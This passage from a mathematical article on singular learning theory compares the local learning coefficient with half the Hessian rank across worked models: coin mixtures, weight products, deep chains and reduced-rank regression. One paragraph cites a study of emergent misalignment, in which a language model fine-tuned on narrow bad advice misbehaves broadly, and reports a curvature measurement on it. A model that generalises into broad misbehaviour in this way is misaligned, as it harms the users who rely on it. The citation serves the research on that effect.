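which is the loss u² + s⁴ under other names. Moving w from 0 to 0.1 changes the slope of the prediction by only 0.01, and the squared error by 0.0001. The cause is a symmetry: w and −w give the same prediction, so the prediction can't change to first order at w = 0.

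Whether a minimum has a quartic direction depends on the target as well as the model. If the true slope is 1, the minima are at w = 1 and w = −1, and the loss near w = 1 is approximately b² + 4(w − 1)². The Hessian there has rank 2, and λ = 1.

### A mixture of two coins

Mixture models, which treat data as coming from several unobserved groups, have quartic minima without any squared weight in their definition. Kurumadani works out a case with two binomial components, which can stand for two coins. Someone picks one of the coins with equal probability, tosses it twice and records the number of heads. The coins land heads with probabilities ½ + θ₁ − θ₂ and ½ + θ₂. If the data really come from a single fair coin, the minimum is at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, and near it

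K = θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ + 8θ₁²θ₂² − 16θ₁θ₂³ + …

The two coins' heads probabilities average ½ + θ₁/2, so θ₁ changes the expected number of heads. When θ₁ = 0, the parameter θ₂ moves the two probabilities equally far from ½ in opposite directions, which leaves the expected number at 1. Its only effect on the data is to raise the probabilities of two heads and of two tails from ¼ to ¼ + θ₂² each. Coins with heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore have an excess loss of only 0.0008, compared with 0.041, about 50 times as much, when both probabilities are 0.6.

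In the low-loss set, θ₁ is of order ε^(1/2) and θ₂ is of order ε^(1/4). The mixed terms are then of order ε^(3/2) and ε^(5/4), which are negligible compared with ε, so λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾. With one toss per coin, the data would depend only on the average heads probability, so changing θ₂ would not change the loss and λ would be ½.

Kurumadani gets ¾ by resolution of singularities, and this case is small enough to show how that method works. Substitute θ₁ = θ₂²q, which gives

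K = θ₂⁴(q² + 8 − 16qθ₂ + …).

The bracket is positive near θ₂ = 0, so K behaves like θ₂⁴. The substitution also multiplies areas by θ₂². The integral of K^z therefore contains the integral of θ₂^(4z+2), which diverges when 4z + 2 = −1, at z = −¾. Since q must stay bounded, this substitution covers only points where θ₁ is at most a constant times θ₂². Other substitutions cover the rest of the neighbourhood and produce exponents of ¾ and 1. The coefficient λ is the smallest exponent, ¾.

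### Kurumadani's formula

Kurumadani calls a model semi-regular at a minimum if its Fisher information matrix has rank r greater than zero. For semi-regular models that match the truth and meet a further condition on the flat directions,

λ = ½ (r + (d − r)/m).

Here m is the lowest order at which movement along the flat directions changes the log-probabilities in a way that the r first-order changes can't reproduce. The loss then rises at order 2m along those directions. This m is different from the multiplicity in the volume law, which is 1 whenever the formula applies. In the coin example, d = 2, r = 1 and m = 2, so λ = ¾. Since 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters, each curved direction counts as one parameter and each flat direction as 1/m of a parameter.

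The search for m starts with r linearly independent first derivatives of the log-probability. A linear change of coordinates makes the other first derivatives vanish. The next step checks the second derivatives along the flat directions. If one of them is a combination of the r first derivatives, a change of coordinates such as θ₁′ = θ₁ + cθ₂² removes it. If all of them can be removed, the search moves on to third order, and it stops at the first order with a derivative that is independent of those r. Kurumadani points out that this procedure doesn't require averaging over the data, which expanding K directly would.

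The model (a − b²)x has a curved valley. Its b² term changes predictions in the same way that a does. One change of coordinates removes b completely, so no independent change ever appears and λ = ½. In the squared-weight model w²x + b, changing w² alters the slope, which b can't do, so the search stops at m = 2.

The further condition requires every flat direction to produce an independent change at the same order m. The loss u² + s⁴ + t⁶ does not meet this condition, but the sum rule still gives λ = ½ + ¼ + ⅙ = 11/12. The sum rule also covers minima with no curved directions, such as s⁴ + t⁶, where λ = 5/12.

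With exactly one flat direction, the residual term from the splitting lemma depends on a single variable, so it is either identically zero or begins with an even power 2m. In the first case λ = (d − 1)/2, and in the second λ = (d − 1)/2 + 1/(2m). For two parameters and rank 1, the possible values are ½ and the sequence ¾, ⅔, ⅝ and so on, which decreases towards ½, so a value such as 0.7 can't occur.

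### More components and free shares

The gap between λ and half the rank can grow with the size of the model. Suppose a mixture has H binomial components in fixed proportions, each with two or more tosses, and the truth is a single component. Kurumadani shows that the only minimum has every component equal to the true one. Moving any of the components changes the predictions in the same way to first order, so the Hessian has rank 1 however many components there are. The other H − 1 directions are quartic, and

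λ = (H + 1)/4.

With ten components, λ is 2.75, while half the rank is ½ and half the parameter count is 5. At a million data points, the corresponding free-energy penalties are 38, 7 and 69 nats. Each extra component therefore adds half as much to the penalty as a regular parameter would. The result doesn't depend on the binomial distribution and also holds for Poisson components.

A real mixture model usually has to learn the proportions as well. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives the two coins the shares ½ + τ and ½ − τ, with τ free to vary. After a change of coordinates,

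K = (1 − 2τ)²θ₁² + 8((1 + 2τ)/(1 − 2τ))²θ₂⁴ + …

When both coins are fair, the shares do not affect the data, so every point on the line θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 is a minimum. Away from that line τ affects K, but for small τ it changes the two coefficients only slightly. K therefore lies between constant multiples of θ₁² + θ₂⁴, and λ is still ¾. The minima form a smooth one-dimensional family, but the Hessian has two zero eigenvalues, so λ exceeds half the rank.

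The original formula doesn't apply to all three parameters together, because changing τ alone never changes the predictions. Kurumadani therefore holds τ constant and counts only θ₁ and θ₂. The same method gives an upper bound for larger mixtures with free shares. If the truth has H₀ components, the model has H, and there are at least 2H₀ tosses, the smallest λ among the minima is at most (3H₀ + H − 2)/4. This number comes from the sum rule. The positions and shares of the true components make up 2H₀ − 1 curved directions, which add ½ each. Each of the H − H₀ spare components coincides with a true one and adds ¼ for its displacement, but nothing for its share, because changing the share alone doesn't change the predictions.

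### A small curvature hidden under the quartic

An exactly zero eigenvalue requires an exact coincidence, such as a true slope of exactly zero in the squared-weight model. Suppose instead that the true slope is −δ/2 for some small positive δ. The model w²x + b can't produce a negative slope, so its best setting is still w = 0, and the excess loss becomes b² + δw² + w⁴. In the earlier notation,

K = u² + δs² + s⁴.

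The Hessian eigenvalues are 2 and 2δ. The rank is therefore 2, and λ is 1 for every positive δ, however small. (The Fisher information along w is still zero. It differs from the Hessian here because the model can't match the truth.)

The quadratic and quartic terms in s both equal δ² when s² = δ. At tolerances well above δ², most of the low-loss set has s² much larger than δ, so the quartic term sets its width and the area is close to 3.50 ε^(3/4). At tolerances well below δ², the quadratic term sets the width and the area is close to πε/√δ. For δ = 0.001, the change happens around ε = 10⁻⁶. The exponent in the table is the slope of log V against log ε at that tolerance.

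| Tolerance ε | ε/δ² | Area | Exponent at that tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 0.00338 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0000817 | 0.88 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.00000099 | 1.00 |

At tolerances between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, estimating λ from the volume would give about ¾, which is below half the rank. The bound λ ≥ r/2 applies only to the limiting exponent, which is 1. A tolerance of ε corresponds to about 1/ε data points. With δ = 0.001, the free energy grows roughly as ¾ log n until n approaches a million, and later as log n.

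The crossover tolerance depends on the power of the higher-order term. For δs² + s^(2a), the two terms are equal at a tolerance of about δ^(a/(a−1)), which is δ² for a quartic and δ^(3/2) for a sixth power. As a grows, the crossover tolerance approaches δ, its value for a quadratic term alone.

Ignoring small eigenvalues when counting the rank does not fix the discrepancy. With δ = 0.001 the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.002, so any cutoff between them lowers half the rank from 1 to ½, but the exponent is ¾ over a wide range of tolerances. MacKay's effective dimension, which Muta and Imaizumi bound above by the rank, discounts small eigenvalues gradually. Half of it is about 1 for a cutoff far below 0.002, ¾ at 0.002, and 0.54 at 0.02. It does not level off at ¾ because it is computed from the eigenvalues, which don't depend on the quartic term.

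### Measuring the power along a line

One way to look for quartic directions in a trained network is to move along a line and fit the power at which the loss rises. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this in the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training such a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others, and Nadaf tested whether the weight directions involved were flat. The fitted power was 4.00 on an artificial quartic, which confirms that the method could detect one. It was 2.001 along the directions linked to misbehaviour and 2.002 along matched random directions. The misbehaviour directions had about seven times as much total curvature as the random ones, which affects the constant in the volume law but not λ.

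If the loss along a line is δt² + t⁴, the fitted power at distance t is 2 plus twice the quartic term's share of the rise in loss. A fitted power of 2.001 would mean the quartic term supplied about 0.05% of the rise at the distances used, which is good evidence that the measured directions were not quartic.

A fitted power near 2 is much weaker evidence about the rest of parameter space, because a line must follow a flat direction closely to reveal it. For K = u² + s⁴, the loss along a line tilted one degree away from the s-axis is about 0.0003t² + t⁴. The fitted power is close to 2 when t is well below 0.017, even though the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. A random direction among billions of parameters will almost always have some component along a curved direction, so its fitted power will be near 2 at short distances even if most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero.

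## Two weights multiplied together

The smallest two-layer network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so it predicts abx. Suppose the data follow y = cx plus noise, where x again has mean 0 and variance 1. The excess loss is

K = (ab − c)².

The predictions depend only on the slope ab, so the network has one effective parameter, like the model (a + b)x. In the sum model, half the Hessian rank equals the local learning coefficient λ at every minimum. The same is true of the product model when the true slope c is non-zero, but when c = 0 the equality fails at the minimum a = b = 0.

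### A curve of minima

Let c = 1. The minima form the hyperbola ab = 1. At each minimum, the Hessian has rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²). Its eigenvalues are 2(a² + b²) and 0, so its rank is 1.

We can find λ by using p = ab − 1 and a as the new coordinates. This change is smooth and invertible because a is never zero on the hyperbola ab = 1. In these coordinates K = p², which does not depend on a, so λ = ½ = r/2 and the multiplicity m is 1.

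The curvature varies a lot along the hyperbola. The non-zero eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the two points give identical predictions. At a small tolerance ε, the low-loss strip is about 1.41√ε wide at the first point and 0.20√ε at the second. The Hessian rank and λ are the same at both points.

### A quartic term that cancels

Moving from (1, 1) along the flat direction raises a and lowers b by the same amount. After a step of t, the product is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², so the loss is exactly t⁴. The local learning coefficient λ is ½ here, compared with ¾ for u² + s⁴, even though both losses have a Hessian of rank 1 at the minimum and are quartic along the flat direction.

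The loss rises along the straight line but stays at zero along the curve a = 1 + t, b = 1/(1 + t), which starts in the same direction. At t = 0.1, the line reaches (1.1, 0.9), where the loss is 0.0001, while the curve reaches about (1.1, 0.909).

Writing a = 1 + u + v and b = 1 + u − v shows what the straight line misses. The loss becomes

K = (2u + u² − v²)² = 4u² − 4uv² + v⁴ + …

When v² is about as large as u, the three terms shown are of similar size. Their sum is (2u − v²)², which is zero along the parabola u = v²/2, an approximation to the hyperbola. Dropping the mixed term leaves 4u² + v⁴, which has λ = ¾.

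The splitting lemma gives a general correction. With one curved direction u, the relevant terms of the loss are

½μu² + q(v)u + k(v),

where μ is the second derivative along u, q is quadratic in the flat coordinates and k is quartic. For fixed v the lowest point is at u = −q/μ, and the loss there is k − q²/(2μ). This is the quartic part of the residual term h. At (1, 1), μ = 8, q = −4v² and k = v⁴, so the correction is 16v⁴/16 and nothing remains. (The higher-order parts of h vanish too, because the hyperbola is a curve of exact minima.)

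Third derivatives that mix flat and curved directions contribute to the quartic part of h, so one can read it off only after the splitting change of coordinates. The valley floor is the lowest point of each slice, so h is never larger than the loss along the flat axes. Muta and Imaizumi use in their proof the rule that a smaller loss can't have a larger coefficient. Reading the powers along the flat axes can therefore overestimate λ but never underestimate it.

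The mistake changes the volume substantially. For v between −½ and ½, the true low-loss area is about 1.92√ε, while the loss 4u² + v⁴ would give 3.50ε^(3/4), which is 55 times too small at ε = 10⁻⁸. Fitting a power along a straight line, as Nadaf did, would give exactly 4 at (1, 1), suggesting a quartic direction that doesn't exist.

The quartic term in Kurumadani's two-coin model can't be cancelled, because the model's two parameters change different features of the data. In the network abx, u and v can change only the slope. When a model's predictions depend on a single number and some parameter changes that number to first order, this change can always cancel a higher-order one, so λ = ½.

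### Two lines of minima that cross

Now let the true slope be zero. The loss is K = a²b², and its minima are the two coordinate axes, a = 0 and b = 0, which form a cross.

Points on the arms away from the crossing behave much like points on the hyperbola. At (1, 0), the only non-zero entry of the Hessian is the second derivative in b, which is 2, so the rank is 1. Using ab and a as coordinates again gives λ = ½ and m = 1.

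At the crossing the second derivatives 2b², 2a² and 4ab all vanish. The Hessian is the zero matrix and half its rank is 0. To find λ, take the square where a and b run from −1 to 1 and measure the area where |ab| < √ε. By symmetry it is enough to consider positive a and b and multiply by 4. If a is below √ε, every b is allowed, which contributes an area of √ε. If a is larger, b must be below √ε/a, and integrating this from a = √ε to 1 gives ½√ε log(1/ε). In total,

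V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε).

For small ε the second term dominates, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

| Tolerance ε | Area for a² | Area for a²b² | Ratio | Exponent for a²b² at that tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.4 | 1.32 | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 | 0.224 | 5.6 | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.004 | 0.0316 | 7.9 | 0.44 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.00408 | 10.2 | 0.45 |

The last column is the slope of log V against log ε. It approaches ½ slowly because the area also contains a logarithmic factor. Even at ε = 10⁻⁸, using this slope to estimate λ would give a value about 10% too low.

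The logarithm comes from the low-loss strips along the arms. At distance t from the crossing, a strip is 2√ε/t wide. The stretch from t = 0.01 to 0.1 is ten times wider than the stretch from 0.1 to 1 but ten times shorter, so the two have equal area. The strips have this form down to a distance of about ε^(1/4), and the number of tenfold stretches between there and 1 grows like log(1/ε). The square within ε^(1/4) of the crossing lies entirely in the low-loss set and has area 4√ε, which is the first term of V. At ε = 10⁻⁸, this square holds about 10% of the low-loss area.

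David Kewei Lin's *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* finds the same pattern in the integral of exp(−Nxy), where all but a constant multiple of 1/N comes from the arms, which the post calls "legs". The integral's leading term, (log N)/N, is the same for a square of any size. Similarly, using a smaller square around the crossing changes the coefficient of √ε in V(ε) but not the term 2√ε log(1/ε). The multiplicity is therefore a property of the crossing, although most of the volume lies along the arms.

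A small non-zero slope c removes the crossing, but at coarse tolerances, where √ε is well above c, the low-loss area is still close to that of the cross. Once √ε is well below c, the area is about 4√ε log(1/c), and the logarithmic factor no longer grows as ε shrinks. For c = 0.01, the change happens around ε = 10⁻⁴, or about 10,000 data points, which is roughly the number needed to begin distinguishing the slope from zero. The coefficient λ is ½ on both sides of this change, and only the multiplicity differs.

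### Why a zero Hessian does not mean zero complexity

The zero Hessian at the crossing means that small changes to a or b don't alter the slope to first order, so the functions near the crossing are all very similar. Within a distance of 0.1 from the crossing, the slope ab is never larger than 0.005, whereas within the same distance of (1, 0) it reaches about 0.1. Muta and Imaizumi bound the number of functions needed to approximate every function in a small ball of radius δ to within an error of order δ². When the Hessian has rank zero, one function is enough.

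λ is zero only if the loss is zero throughout a neighbourhood. At the crossing, a = b = 0, either weight can change without raising the loss while the other stays at zero, but changing both raises it. For example, the loss along the diagonal a = b = t is t⁴. The second derivatives at the crossing are all zero because this increase is fourth order, so half the Hessian rank is 0.

Under Bayesian learning, the network still has to learn from the data that the slope is zero. Its expected prediction error is about λ/n = 1/(2n), the same as when the true slope is 1. Replacing λ with half the rank at the crossing would give an error of zero to this order. Half the rank also underestimates the free energy. At a million data points, averaging exp(−nK) over the square gives a penalty of 4.96 nats for a²b², compared with 7.03 for a² and zero for a loss that is zero everywhere.

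The Hessian's rank is at most 2λ, so a small λ forces a small rank, but the rank can be small even when λ is not. This matters for an argument by Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*. They study networks whose activation raises its input to a fixed power, and look for parameters where the Jacobian (the matrix of first-order changes in the network's function) loses rank. They say λ is half the Jacobian's rank if the quadratic approximation to the loss is exact, and interpret this as a bias towards low-rank parameters.

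The quadratic approximation is zero at the crossing, so it is not exact there. The rank of the Jacobian falls from 1 on the arms to 0 at the crossing, but λ stays at ½. A Bayesian learner favours the crossing, but only through the term −(m − 1) log log n, which lowers the free energy by 2.6 nats at a million data points.

Kohn and colleagues also prove that, for large enough powers, the Jacobian loses rank exactly where some hidden unit is inactive or redundant. A unit is inactive if its incoming weights or its outgoing weights are all zero. The equivalence fails for networks as small as abx, where the hidden unit is inactive everywhere on the cross but the rank falls only at the crossing. Their proof relies partly on an inactive unit adding dimensions to the set of parameters with the same function. They show that it adds at least one fewer than the smaller of the widths of the two neighbouring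 layers, which is zero for a network with one input and one output.

### Products of powers

The cross is a case of a general rule for products. If

K = w₁^(2k₁) · w₂^(2k₂) · …

with every kᵢ at least 1, then λ at the origin is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2kᵢ), and m is the number of weights that attain it. Any parameter missing from the product is dead.

This follows from the rule for products of functions in separate variables, because w^(2k) on its own has coefficient 1/(2k) and multiplicity 1. For a²b², both factors have coefficient ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2, which matches the area.

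A product of powers is small as soon as one factor is small enough, so only the weight with the highest power determines λ. A sum such as u² + s⁴ is small only if both terms are small, so each term adds to λ.

Shaowei Lin states a more general rule, in which the volume element also contains a factor wᵢ^(hᵢ) and each weight's number is (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ). Every calculation by resolution of singularities ends by applying this rule. In the two-coin mixture, for example, the weight that determines the coefficient has h = 2 and 2k = 4, so the coefficient is ¾.

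Lau and colleagues use the loss a²b⁴ to illustrate a small coefficient. The rule gives λ = ¼ and m = 1 at the origin. The exact area in the square from −1 to 1 is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), which confirms this. The minima again form a cross, but its arms differ:

- On the arm a = 0, away from the origin, the loss is quadratic in a. The rank is 1 and λ = ½.
- On the arm b = 0, away from the origin, the loss is quartic in b. The rank is 0 and λ = ¼.

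At the origin, λ is therefore above half the Hessian rank there, which is 0, and below half the rank at some neighbouring minima, as the limit from neighbouring minima allows. Most of the low-loss area lies along the arm b = 0. At ε = 10⁻⁸ and a distance of 1 from the origin, b can vary by 0.01 around that arm, while a can vary by 0.0001 around the arm a = 0.

This loss arises when a network predicts ab²x and the true slope is zero. Graziani's network b·aᵏxᵏ with k = 2 has the same loss, apart from a constant factor and the names of the weights. For general k, λ is 1/(2k) at the origin when the target is zero, and ½ for every non-zero target the network can match. With k = 3 and a million data points, λ log n is 2.3 nats for the zero target and 6.9 nats for any other target the network can match.

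Graziani points out that the functions this network can compute form a straight line, and zero is an ordinary point on that line. The drop in λ comes from how the weights map onto the line. Near a = 0, the output changes very little with a, so many settings of the weights compute nearly the zero function.

A low λ therefore doesn't show that a function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues make this point with a one-parameter model,

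w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the truth is f₂, the minimum is at w = 0, the loss rises as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If the truth is f₁, the minimum is at w = 1, the loss is quadratic there and λ = ½. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler of the two, because λ describes how easily this particular model represents each function.

### A chain of weights

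A deeper network with one unit per layer and no activation function predicts w₁w₂…w_N x. If the true slope is zero, K is the product of all the squared weights. For any N, the rule gives λ = ½ at every minimum, and m is the number of weights that are zero, so m = N at the origin. The Hessian rank is 1 if exactly one weight is zero and 0 if two or more are.

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives exact coefficients for linear networks of any depth and width. When every width is 1, the formula gives λ = ½ and m = N for a zero target, and λ = ½ and m = 1 for a non-zero one. Adding a bias to every layer leaves m unchanged and raises λ by only ½, to 1, because the N biases together shift the output by a single number.

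The multiplicity can matter more than λ at realistic tolerances. David Lin shows that the product of N independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has density (log 1/t)^(N−1)/(N − 1)! at t. Integrating this density from 0 to √ε gives the fraction of the cube [−1, 1]^N where the loss is below ε.

| Weights in the chain | λ | m | Share of the cube with loss below 10⁻⁸ | Exponent at that tolerance |
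|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 2 | ½ | 2 | 0.10% | 0.45 |
| 3 | ½ | 3 | 0.53% | 0.40 |
| 5 | ½ | 5 | 4.8% | 0.31 |
| 10 | ½ | 10 | 56% | 0.12 |

With ten weights, more than half of the cube has a loss below 10⁻⁸. The exponent approaches ½ as the tolerance shrinks, but it passes 0.45 only at a tolerance of about 10⁻⁷⁷. At a million data points, the formula ½ log n − 9 log log n gives −16.7 nats, but the penalty can't be negative because exp(−nK) is never above 1. The formula leaves out a constant that includes log 9! ≈ 12.8 and is too large to ignore here.

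### The four numbers at each point

The table compares λ with half the Hessian rank, the upper limit (d + r)/4, and half the parameter count. Its entries are for k ≥ 2 in the network b·aᵏxᵏ and N ≥ 2 in the chain.

| Minimum | r/2 | λ | m | (d + r)/4 | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)², anywhere on the hyperbola | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¾ | 1 |
| a²b², on an arm | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¾ | 1 |
| a²b², at the crossing | 0 | ½ | 2 | ½ | 1 |
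| a²b⁴, on the arm a = 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ¾ | 1 |
| a²b⁴, on the arm b = 0 | 0 | ¼ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| a²b⁴, at the crossing | 0 | ¼ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| b·aᵏxᵏ with zero target, at the origin | 0 | 1/(2k) | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Chain of N weights with zero target, at the origin | 0 | ½ | N | N/4 | N/2 |

Misreading the loss as quartic at (1, 1) gives λ = ¾. This equals the upper limit for a minimum with two parameters and rank 1, so checking against the limit would not reveal the mistake. For a²b², λ does reach its upper limit of ½ at the origin, where the two lines of minima cross. The loss a⁴ + b⁴ also has λ = ½ at the origin, but the origin is its only minimum and its multiplicity m is 1. The two losses have the same Hessian and λ there, so only m distinguishes them.

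## A two-layer linear network with a spare hidden unit

Muta and Imaizumi compare the Hessian rank with λ in a two-layer linear network that predicts UVx, where x is a list of 3 inputs, V is a 2-by-3 matrix and U is a 10-by-2 matrix. Each of the two hidden units has 3 incoming weights (a row of V) and 10 outgoing weights (a column of U), so the network has d = 2 · (3 + 10) = 26 weights.

The target T is a 10-by-3 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The first output should copy the first input, and the other nine outputs should be zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess loss is

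K = |UV − T|²,

where |·|² adds up the squares of all the entries. The target has rank 1, so one hidden unit is enough to compute it and the other is spare.

Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. It is linear regression with several outputs, in which the rank of the coefficient matrix UV can't exceed the number of hidden units. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, credit the model's exact learning coefficients to a 2005 paper by Aoyagi and Watanabe.

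### Three minima that compute the same function

Muta and Imaizumi pick three exact minima. In all of them, the first hidden unit has a weight of 1 from the first input, a weight of 1 to the first output, and no other non-zero weights. Only the spare unit differs:

- At the first minimum, it has a weight of 1 to the second output, but all its incoming weights are zero.
- At the second, it has a weight of 1 from the second input, but all its outgoing weights are zero.
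- At the third, all 13 of its weights are zero.

If U changes by a small matrix A and V by a small matrix B, the product UV changes to first order by AV + UB, so the Hessian rank r is the number of linearly independent matrices of this form.

Each of the 10 rows of AV can be any combination of the rows of V, so the matrices AV have 10 · rank V dimensions. Each of the 3 columns of UB can be any combination of the columns of U, which gives 3 · rank U dimensions. The two sets overlap in the matrices that satisfy both restrictions, and these have rank U · rank V dimensions. Hence

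r = 10 · rank V + 3 · rank U − rank U · rank V.

| Minimum | rank U | rank V | r | r/2 | λ | (d + r)/4 | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.75 | 13 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9.5 | 13 |

The first hidden unit contributes 12 to the Hessian rank at every minimum. At the first minimum, the spare unit adds 2, because a new weight from the second or third input would immediately affect the second output. A new weight from the first input would too, but the first hidden unit can already make that change. At the second minimum, the spare unit adds 9, one for each output other than the first. At the third, it adds nothing, because changing its incoming weights has no effect while its outgoing weights are zero, and vice versa.

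The local learning coefficient equals half the Hessian rank at the first two minima because the equality condition holds. Near the first, the minima form a smooth surface of dimension 12. The spare unit's 10 outgoing weights can take any values, and trading weights between the units and within the first one adds two more dimensions. The Hessian also has 26 − 14 = 12 zero eigenvalues. Near the second minimum, the surface has dimension 3 + 2 = 5, and the Hessian has 26 − 21 = 5 zero eigenvalues.

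At the third minimum, λ exceeds half the rank by 1. The Hessian there has one eigenvalue of 4, eleven of 2 and fourteen of exactly zero. Any reasonable cutoff therefore gives a rank of 12, so small eigenvalues do not cause the difference.

### The missing 1

At the third minimum, the spare unit affects the loss at fourth order. Let p be its outgoing weights to the nine outputs other than the first, and let q be its incoming weights from the two inputs other than the first. Its remaining two weights are p₀, to the first output, and q₀, from the first input.

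Twelve entries of UV lie in the first row or the first column. The first hidden unit can change each of them to first order, so we can use the errors in those entries as coordinates y. The other 18 entries form a 9-by-2 block. When y = 0, this block is

pqᵀ/(1 − p₀q₀),

where pqᵀ is the matrix of all products pᵢqⱼ. When y isn't zero, the block changes only by terms that multiply an entry of y by something small. K therefore lies between constant multiples of

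|y|² + |p|²|q|².

The first part has exponent 12/2 = 6. In the second part, |p|² has exponent 9/2 and |q|² has exponent 2/2 = 1. By the product rule, their product has the smaller exponent, 1, with multiplicity 1. The exponents of the two parts add, so λ = 6 + 1 = 7. The second part is the loss a²b² of the two-weight network with lists of weights in place of a and b, and half the Hessian rank leaves out its contribution for the same reason.

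The lists p and q account for 11 of the 14 flat directions. The other three come from mixing the hidden units. For any invertible 2-by-2 matrix G, replacing U by UG⁻¹ and V by GV leaves UV unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. One of G's four entries only rescales the spare unit's weights, which does nothing when they are all zero. Changing the other three moves the parameters in three independent directions.

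The product pqᵀ is zero when q = 0, which is two conditions, or when p = 0, which is nine. The low-loss volume is much larger around q = 0. If p and q range over balls of radius 1, the fraction of the volume where |p|²|q|² is below ε is about 1.29ε, and |p| is above ½ in about 99% of that region. Most of the low-loss region around the third minimum therefore lies close to minima like the first, where the spare unit has outgoing weights but no incoming ones. The limit from neighbouring minima is consistent with this, since half the Hessian rank at those neighbours is 7.

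Half the Hessian rank gives the wrong Bayesian comparison between the first and third minima. At a million data points, a difference of 1 in the coefficient changes the log posterior probability by 13.8 nats, so the half-ranks of 7 and 6 would make the third minimum about a million times more probable than the first. The true λ is 7 at both, with multiplicity 1, so their posterior probabilities differ only by a factor that doesn't grow with n.

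This can also happen when the spare unit's weights are nonzero. Suppose both hidden units have a weight of 1 from the first input and a weight of ½ to the first output. Their contributions add up to the right prediction, U and V both have rank 1, and a suitable mixing matrix G turns this minimum into one with an all-zero spare unit. The original minimum also has r = 12 and λ = 7.

### Several spare units

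Now let the network have m₁ inputs, m₂ outputs and h hidden units, with h smaller than both m₁ and m₂, and let the target have rank ρ. At the most degenerate minima, ρ hidden units compute the target and the other h − ρ have only zero weights. The Hessian rank there is ρ(m₁ + m₂ − ρ). Muta and Imaizumi use Aoyagi and Watanabe's result to obtain

λ = ½ [ρ(m₁ + m₂ − ρ) + κ],

where κ is the smallest value of

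j(m₂ − ρ) + (m₁ − ρ − j)(h − ρ − j)

for whole numbers j from 0 to h − ρ. Half the rank is the first part of this formula, so it falls short by κ/2.

The residual term is now comparable to |PQ|², where P contains the spare units' outgoing weights and Q their incoming weights, excluding the ρ directions that the target uses on each side. PQ can vanish in several ways, depending on the rank j of Q. Restricting Q to rank j takes (m₁ − ρ − j)(h − ρ − j) conditions, and P must then be zero on a j-dimensional space, which takes another j(m₂ − ρ). The smallest total over the possible values of j is κ, and each of these κ conditions contributes ½ to the exponent. In the example with 3 inputs and 10 outputs, j = 0 gives 2 conditions and j = 1 gives 9, so κ = 2.

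With more than one spare unit, the combination that gives the smallest learning coefficient can lie between the extremes. For example, a network with 4 inputs, 3 hidden units and 4 outputs has d = 24 weights. If the target is zero and every weight is zero, all three hidden units are spare.

| j | Conditions on P | Conditions on Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
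| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

For j = 1, one unit's incoming weights are free and its four outgoing weights are fixed, which gives four conditions. Each of the other two units must have incoming weights proportional to the first unit's, which adds three conditions per unit. The total is κ = 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so λ = 5.

At this minimum, r/2 = 0, λ = 5, (d + r)/4 = 6 and d/2 = 12. Treating P and Q as two separate blocks, as in |p|²|q|², would give 12/2 = 6, which is too high because PQ can be zero when neither P nor Q is. That value equals the upper limit (d + r)/4. Graziani's tighter version of the limit is no lower here, because rescaling zero weights leaves them at zero.

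The correct coefficient also equals half the Hessian rank at some minima arbitrarily close to the point where all weights are zero. When V has rank 1, U has rank 2 and UV = 0, the Hessian rank is 4 · 1 + 4 · 2 − 1 · 2 = 10, and half of it is 5.

A simple test shows whether half the rank is exact at a given minimum of the two-layer model. After a suitable mixing of the hidden units, the number that have zero weights on both sides is

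h + ρ − rank U − rank V.

Half the Hessian rank equals λ if and only if this number is zero. It is 0 at the first two of the 26-parameter network's three minima and 1 at the third.

### The cost of a spare unit

Fitting a reduced-rank regression usually requires choosing the number of hidden units. If the target is the rank-1 matrix T, λ is 6 with one hidden unit, and the smallest λ at any exact minimum is 7 with two. The second unit therefore raises the free energy by log n, or 13.8 nats at a million data points. Half the Hessian rank at the third minimum is still 6, so using it in place of λ would give no increase.

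The Bayesian information criterion errs in the other direction. Drton and Plummer note that people applying it to this model usually use the dimension of the set of matrices the model can produce, not the number of weights. That dimension is 12 with one hidden unit and 22 with two, so the criterion adds a penalty of 5 · log n, or 69 nats, for the second unit. Simulation studies had found that the criterion tends to choose too small a rank, which Drton and Plummer attribute to the gap between dimension and λ.

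The published exact coefficients for networks with 3 inputs and 5 outputs agree with the formula for κ. The table shows the coefficients for two hidden units, alongside half the Hessian rank at the most degenerate minimum.

| Rank of target | r/2 | λ | Half the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
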